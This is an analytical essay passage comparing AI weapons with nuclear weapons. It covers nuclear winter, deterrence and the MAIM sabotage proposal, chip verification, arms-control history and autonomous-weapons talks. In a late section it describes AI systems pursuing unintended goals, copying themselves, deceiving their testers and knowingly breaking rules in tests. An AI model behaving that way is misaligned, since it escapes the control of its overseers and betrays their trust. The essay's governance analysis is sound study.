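In Xia's worst case, about 1.4 billion people would still have food, roughly the world's population in the 1870s. Australia could still feed itself because its wheat would suffer much less than crops in the north, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. Both would probably receive many refugees. Some people would almost certainly survive, and the study does not support the claim that nuclear war would cause extinction. Toon compares nuclear winter with the asteroid impact that wiped out about three quarters of known species 66 million years ago, but describes the impact as more extreme.

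In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that survivors of a global collapse would probably rebuild. They would not have to invent farming, printing or electricity again, because books, tools and trained people would remain. Cities would be full of steel and copper, already mined and refined. The climate would also recover, since most of the soot would be gone after ten or fifteen years. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet most of its states and trading cities survived.

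Those who are less hopeful point out that plague killed people but left barns, fields and workshops intact. Medieval villages also grew most of their own food, while a modern city relies on distant farms, refineries and computer chip factories that depend on one another. A country that lost its chip suppliers might keep its tractors running for ten years with parts from old ones, but then be unable to replace them. MacAskill worries that people have already burned much of the easily reached coal, which would make a second industrial revolution harder. Survivors might also fight over what was left, possibly with the remaining nuclear weapons.

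The case for eventual recovery seems stronger, mainly because so many people and so much knowledge would survive in places that nobody attacked. But recovery could take a very long time. A population of 1.4 billion growing by 1 percent a year would need almost 160 years to return to 6.7 billion. A collapse that long would be lasting by ordinary standards, even if later historians considered it an interruption.

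### Which attacks could end society?

A single nuclear bomb on one city would not end society if the war stopped there. Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered from the bombings of 1945, which is good evidence for this, and no study of nuclear winter contradicts it.

The effects of a regional war between India and Pakistan are harder to judge. It could destroy both as working states, since even the smallest war in Xia's table kills 27 million people directly. Whether other countries would starve depends on how Indian and Pakistani cities burn and whether food exporters keep selling. Global collapse is possible after a war with 100 small weapons, but present evidence does not show that it is likely. The risk is more serious with several hundred larger weapons.

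General nuclear war is the best support for premise 4. It would probably cause national collapse in the countries that fought it, regardless of who is right about soot. If tens of millions of tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere, collapse would spread across much of the northern hemisphere. Parts of the south might keep their governments and enough food, so "the end of society" reasonably describes what most people would experience, but probably not what would happen everywhere. Premise 4 also depends on how likely one use is to escalate into such a war, and that escalation is far from certain.

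Hardly any of these effects would follow from an attack that killed as many people without soot or radiation. Suppose a drone swarm killed 100,000 people in a city. The hospitals, power lines and warehouses would still be standing, and harvests abroad would be normal. Even a thousand such attacks, killing 100 million people, would not dim the sun. They could destroy the countries they hit and badly disrupt trade, but neutral countries could still grow food. A contagious pathogen is different because it spreads from country to country by itself.

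The soot comes from burning cities, however, and a city can burn without a nuclear explosion, as Tokyo did. A swarm carrying incendiaries that set fire to a hundred dense cities within a few days could pose the same climate risk as a hundred atomic bombs. There would be no such risk if the swarm shot people one at a time, unless the victim retaliated with nuclear weapons.

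## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

Some AI weapons could kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, though few could threaten society as a general nuclear war would. The claim that AI weapons are comparable to nuclear weapons may mean only that they could do as much harm. It may also mean that AI weapons draw rival states into the same kind of standoff, or that governments can control them by the same methods. One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, an engineered virus might kill as many people as a nuclear bomb, but inspectors cannot count viruses as they count missiles.

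### What researchers use the analogy for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Some study the 1940s, when governments first tried to control the bomb. Others study deterrence, treaties and inspection, or the safety rules for nuclear power stations.

Hatz found that many of these works do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Some borrow terms such as deterrence to describe a rivalry precisely, some identify mistakes to avoid, and others cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to show that great powers once took such ideas seriously. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concluded that a leading AI laboratory should not plan to leave its safety work to the last moment, because even wartime secrecy would not keep its rivals far behind. That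 lesson is about spies and deadlines, so it holds even though a bomb and a computer program have little in common.

Hatz's review cannot settle whether AI weapons resemble nuclear ones. It included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear case and made recommendations, so it was less likely to include writers who thought the comparison worthless. It also excluded works that argue for extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons. Most of the 43 works it included are about advanced AI in general.

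### The two technologies compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI weapons and the models behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of harm | Two attacks and more than 2,000 tests | No attack yet on a nuclear scale |
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips, plus drone factories or laboratories for some weapons |
| Number of makers | Nine states | Many companies in several countries |
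| Civilian use | Power and medicine, mostly without bomb-grade material | Almost anything the same model can do |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs new material | A copy of a model costs almost nothing |
| Attribution | Usually possible, from radar tracks or debris | Often hard for cyberattacks and pathogens |
| Defence | Very little against a large attack | Varies, from software repairs to vaccines and nets |
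| Visibility to inspectors | Silos, plants and radioactive material | Large data centres, but not software |
| Control by the owner | Does nothing until someone sets it off | May act in ways its owner did not intend |

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in its civilian uses and in how easily it can be copied. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so a plant that makes it is a warning sign. AI gives no comparable warning sign, because the system that helps a chemist find a medicine may also help a terrorist find a poison. Once a company has published a model, nobody can recall it, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further.

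The best evidence for the comparison is that both technologies have a physical bottleneck, since building a bomb requires uranium and training a leading model requires advanced chips. But every additional bomb needs more uranium, whereas a thief who steals a finished model skips training, the most expensive step. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and many more to run thousands of copies at once.

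Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. Most of those firms depend on the same few chip suppliers, so AI is easier to contain than the number of makers suggests.

### Would threats of retaliation work?

The chance of retaliation, p in the deterrence formula p × C > G, depends on the victim knowing whom to punish. A missile leaves a track on radar, while a pathogen may spread for weeks before anyone suspects an attack. If investigators could identify the attacker only one time in five, p could not be higher than 20 percent. It would probably be lower, since a government only 60 percent sure who attacked might refuse to bomb a city.

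Even so, a low p can be enough to deter an attack when retaliation would hurt the attacker far more than the attack would help it. Poor attribution therefore weakens deterrence less between states with a lot to lose than against a terrorist group. A group with no territory may have little for the victim to strike, so C is small as well.

A state also has to show its enemy what it can do. It can parade missiles and perhaps drone swarms, but if it reveals a software flaw it plans to exploit, the enemy will fix the flaw. If it keeps the flaw secret, the enemy may misjudge whether its threat is real.

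Nuclear deterrence applies fairly well to a state that threatens another with drones, but poorly to cyberattacks and pathogens. A pathogen is the AI weapon most likely to kill on a nuclear scale.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known attempt to build a new kind of deterrence for AI is in *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and so covers much more than weapons. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

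1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals.
2. The rivals know this and would not trust its promises.
3. They can detect such a project and sabotage it.
4. A state that expects sabotage will therefore hold back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical paper, helps explain why anyone would want a new form of deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives as long as both sides can retaliate, so both wait. The paper assumes that the loser of a race to artificial general intelligence is completely dominated, and also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI, so waiting is no longer safe. Sabotage is meant to make waiting safe again by preventing any state from winning while the others wait.

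The first premise may be false. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that even superintelligence would struggle against some countermeasures, and critics of the proposal note that China and the United States are only months apart in AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that a small lead could grow very quickly once AI systems did all the research on their own successors, a process it calls an intelligence recursion. Nobody knows whether it would. The scheme requires only that states share the fear that it would, but *Against racing to AGI* warns that in any deterrence regime there is always someone who "doesn't get the word".

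#### Red lines and hidden progress

A threat works best when the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, objects that this is dangerously late and that the recursion has no clear starting point. AI takes over research gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. The objection is stronger now than it was in 2025 because coding agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies.

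Rivals must also be able to see when the line is crossed. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built with less computing power than its American competitors used. A spy agency that watched only data centres could miss a better algorithm, or mistake a harmless expansion of cloud computing for a bid for dominance.

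False alarms would be common even with good spies. Suppose the chance that a rival is close to a breakthrough in any given year is 5 percent. The spies raise the alarm in 90 percent of those years, and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the others. Real alarms come in 4.5 percent of all years and false ones in 9.5 percent, so about two alarms in three are false. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a project that was not close to a breakthrough.

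Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed an exact line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating, and no one has tested the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react, and want states to keep talking about where the limits lie. Their reply is fair but incomplete, because people outside a laboratory may not know that its AI has begun to run the research, whereas everyone can see when a power grid has failed.

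#### Would sabotage work?

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy to disrupt because the data centres are huge, give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and depend on fragile supply chains. MIRI thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay, since developers can restart training from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but didn't stop them.

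Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, because the state loses the project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that continues would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that its rivals could move on to harsher measures. But if those measures include attacks on other targets, they amount to a threat of war, which carries the same danger of escalation that the scheme is meant to reduce.

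In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list unclear red lines, limited visibility and uncertain retaliation among the ways AI differs from the nuclear case. Hendrycks and Khoja say these comparisons are irrelevant, because sabotage is meant to stop a project rather than punish it, and so needs neither retaliation nor proof of who did it. That answers the objection about attribution. But states might have to carry out the threat repeatedly, whereas nuclear deterrence has worked without the weapons being used, and this difference also counts against the proposal.

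Bombing a data centre would be a far larger step than hacking one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls it a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China, and notes that most sabotage by states has happened in wartime. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they say leaders might take the risk if they could see a recursion under way, as President Kennedy risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

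MAIM seems more likely to describe how frightened governments would behave than to keep them from fighting. Hendrycks and Khoja would partly accept this, since they argue that the race itself creates the pressure to sabotage and that their proposal only makes it more orderly. Agreed steps and regular talks would probably be safer than improvised attacks.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against any AI-enabled forces a rival may build. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Their approach is closer than such threats to the second-strike forces that steadied the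 Cold War, because a state that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack first. However, no one can yet say what would protect a country from superintelligence.

### What uranium did for inspectors

Arms control needs something inspectors can measure. A nuclear bomb requires roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, by the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses in its inspections. Both materials are radioactive, and making them takes large, unusual plants. Inspectors can weigh the material, compare the weight with the plant's records, seal the containers and install cameras. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that experts on both sides can check such measurements against the same objective standards. No one has a comparable measurement of whether an AI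 system is dangerous.

Nuclear inspection also failed in the 1980s, when Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the sites Iraq had declared. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) attributes the failure to the agency's mechanical focus on individual facilities. The IAEA later began to judge each country as a whole, drawing on many kinds of information. A verification system for chips that only confirmed what a state declared would be just as easy to evade.

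### Can chips play the same part?

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because fewer organisations can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

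The chips that already exist are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think much of the rest is traceable too, but that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. That would be enough to fill 100 hidden data centres with 10,000 chips each.

Size greatly affects what a satellite can see. The table below uses the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, as its unit.

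| Chips | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Nothing distinctive, since the chips fit in a 12-metre container |

In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but a state that deliberately hid a site would make their work harder and might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

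Inspectors would also need to know what the chips they found were doing. Uranium at 90 percent enrichment is suspicious wherever it turns up, but a chip training a dangerous model looks just like one predicting the weather. Ansari (2026) assessed 20 methods for monitoring and controlling chips in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The methods a treaty would need most, such as a tamper-resistant meter built into each chip, are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training with 95 percent accuracy when the chips' owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who is trying to disguise the training.

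Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. IAEA seals work on the same principle. But Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely.

That may be too long, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer chips. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and the number halves every year. In less than four years it would take fewer than 10,000, the scale at which data centres begin to become hard to detect by satellite. The meters would not yet be in place by then.

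Inspectors could start sooner with simpler methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest counting chips and installing cameras, much as inspectors do at nuclear plants. Inspectors could also limit the flow of data between groups of chips. This would hinder training across the groups but still let a model answer users, because chips that are training a model together have to exchange far more data. Koopmanschap and Barten note that inspectors who still had doubts could insist that the owner switch the chips off.

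These measures are practical, but they require governments to let foreigners into their most valuable laboratories. Soviet leaders refused on-site inspection for much of the Cold War, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so the first arms agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other remote monitoring. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets. AI companies, whose secrets are easier to carry away, have the same worry.

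Even a good system of chip inspection may miss AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that data centres and chips are the only inputs to this research that leave a notable physical trace, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Inspectors would have to depend on interviews, financial records and whistleblowers, which are useful but can't give as much assurance as weighing a container of nuclear material.

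So controlling chips can do part of what controlling uranium did. It could help states enforce a limit on training the largest models, for some years at least, if they began soon. It would do almost nothing to limit a swarm that runs on cheap processors, or a pathogen that someone designs with a model already available for download.

### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority take control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and tested one of its own in 1949. In a 2025 study that Hatz reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues write that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They conclude that a rival will not accept an AI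 agreement that locks in one country's lead.

The lesson is plausible, but one case cannot prove it, and Stalin might have rejected any plan that let foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. The lesson applies uncomfortably well to a treaty based on chips, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply and already restrict what China can buy.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better. It let five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, while the other members agreed not to acquire them in return for help with nuclear power and a promise of talks on disarmament. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. American security guarantees also persuaded some countries not to build one, so the treaty only partly explains the low number.

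Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The United States and China may not be at that point with AI. But they share an interest in keeping the most dangerous models away from terrorists, which is the closest parallel to the 1968 treaty.

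The rest of the bargain fits AI poorly. A state can help another build a nuclear power station without giving it a bomb, but sharing a powerful general model means sharing most of the model's capabilities. The treaty could also rely on each new bomb needing new material, whereas AI models can be copied. Klyman and Piliero note that many models only a generation behind the leading ones are free to download, and a treaty could not recall the downloaded copies.

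An alternative is to limit what states do rather than what they own. Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which American and Soviet ships stopped harassing one another and gave notice of dangerous manoeuvres, without either side having to give up a ship. A similar agreement might require warning before large drone exercises or forbid attacks on nuclear command networks. Each side would often see violations as they happened, although hacking would remain easier to deny than a collision.

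*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, provides for action against a state that builds superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes if diplomacy fails. Such strikes would have the same problem as deterrence by sabotage if the violator has nuclear weapons.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

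States have so far discussed autonomous weapons mainly as conventional arms, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most delegates worry about whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible if it gets this wrong, rather than about the destruction of a city.

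A group of government experts made some progress on 4 September 2026, when it adopted by consensus a report that set out elements for a future agreement but did not say whether the agreement should be legally binding (Prompt Media, *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială*, 2026). Campaigners then asked the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 November, to authorise one year of negotiations on a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out their case.

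They did not get it. The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for the experts to write an agreement over two years and recommend what legal force it should have. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding agreement is "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had just called for negotiations in a committee of the General Assembly.

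That majority has little effect in Geneva, where the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a treaty. The existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these laws require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. But they don't limit how many autonomous weapons a state may build, and the number is what would bring a swarm closer to a nuclear weapon.

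### The United States and China

The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they discussed human control of military decisions. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

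Neither meeting is known to have produced a limit on any weapon or a way of checking one. The incident channel could still be useful. If an American chatbot misread another Chinese ship's cargo, officials could ask Beijing about it before they sent aircraft. Washington and Moscow also began with communication. They set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles nine years later, which may be too long to wait in the case of AI.

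### Does the analogy understate the danger?

Rendall and colleagues think that an AI race, unlike earlier arms races, could lead to people losing control of the technology. It could also end in defeat by a rival or in war, as the nuclear race could. A bomb in storage does nothing, whereas an AI system may pursue goals that its makers did not intend, copy itself to other computers or deceive the people who are testing it. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043.

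If they are right, the nuclear comparison is too reassuring. Deterrence works on leaders who want to survive, but it might not work on software that can copy itself. A country that won the race might also be no safer than its rivals.

However, the argument applies to highly capable general systems, and most AI weapons are nothing like them. Software that guides a drone through its last few hundred metres, for example, cannot take over a country. The evidence also differs from that for nuclear weapons. Doctors counted the dead in Hiroshima, while the case that people could lose control of superintelligence rests on theory, surveys and the misbehaviour of present systems, which knowingly break rules in some tests. That evidence is strong enough to justify precautions, but it can't support a comparison of likely death tolls.

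### Does it mislead?

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons matter more than the similarities. A government that thinks of AI as a nuclear weapon may try to restrict access to it and neglect rules about how companies and armed forces use it. Klyman and Piliero would rather borrow from several fields, including aviation, space law and biological research.

The analogy can also encourage a race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. If the United States and China are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does, talk of a new Manhattan Project could make each expect the other to race.

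A comparison can be useful even if it leads to the wrong controls. Nuclear history is the main record of rival powers living for decades with weapons that either could use to destroy the other, and its false alarms and hurried decisions are warnings that apply to any fast weapon. Klyman and Piliero themselves want the two countries to share safety technology, as the United States did when it explained the coded locks on its nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union.

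Biological weapons are a closer comparison than nuclear weapons for the most lethal candidate AI weapon. They too can spread by copying, come from laboratories that do valuable civilian work, and leave doubt about who released them. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. A treaty on AI weapons that relied only on promises would be open to the same cheating.
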